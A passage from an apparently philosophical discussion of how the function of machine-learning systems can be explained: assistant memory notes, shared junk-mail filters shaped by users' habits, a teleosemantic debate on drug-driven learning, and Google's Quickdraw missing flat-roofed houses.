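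The reply is also less convincing when the system has stored something the user has forgotten. Suppose an assistant saved a note in March that a customer quotes prices in dollars, and in October the customer asks about a bill in pounds. If the assistant answers in dollars, the customer can see the mistake but may not know its cause, having forgotten the note. Notes are usually in plain words, so a customer who can open them may find the cause in a minute. That is easier than finding it in a set of weights, though reading the note doesn't reveal how the model used it.

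If a system updates weights shared by many people, no single user has supplied all the data. For example, some people mark newsletters as junk because that is quicker than unsubscribing, and a shared filter may then start hiding newsletters from people who want them. These people know which messages they want, but they don't know what other users have marked as junk.

It is then unclear what the filter's new state is for. Roloff discusses a comparable case in animals. An animal's brain normally strengthens behaviour that has led to something rewarding, but some drugs trigger the strengthening directly. Garson and David Papineau think the resulting behaviour acquires the function of getting the drug. Roloff thinks it can still have a function derived from the normal learning mechanism, even though that mechanism was working in abnormal conditions. Similarly, one could say that the filter's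 state is for detecting junk, which it does badly, or for detecting what people click away, which it does well. Whichever description is correct, an engineer repairing the filter has to know about both junk mail and clicking habits.

Open environments are the hardest case for this reply, because people can rarely trace which data shaped the system. Facchini and Termine add that such a system runs a high risk of acquiring biases that nobody can detect. Their example is Quickdraw, a Google tool that tries to recognise quick sketches. Suppose it failed to recognise a house with a flat roof. Everyone involved knows what a house is, and each player may remember what they drew. The likely explanation is that most players drew pointed roofs, but confirming it would require a record of the sketches that shaped the network, which knowing more about houses wouldn't provide.
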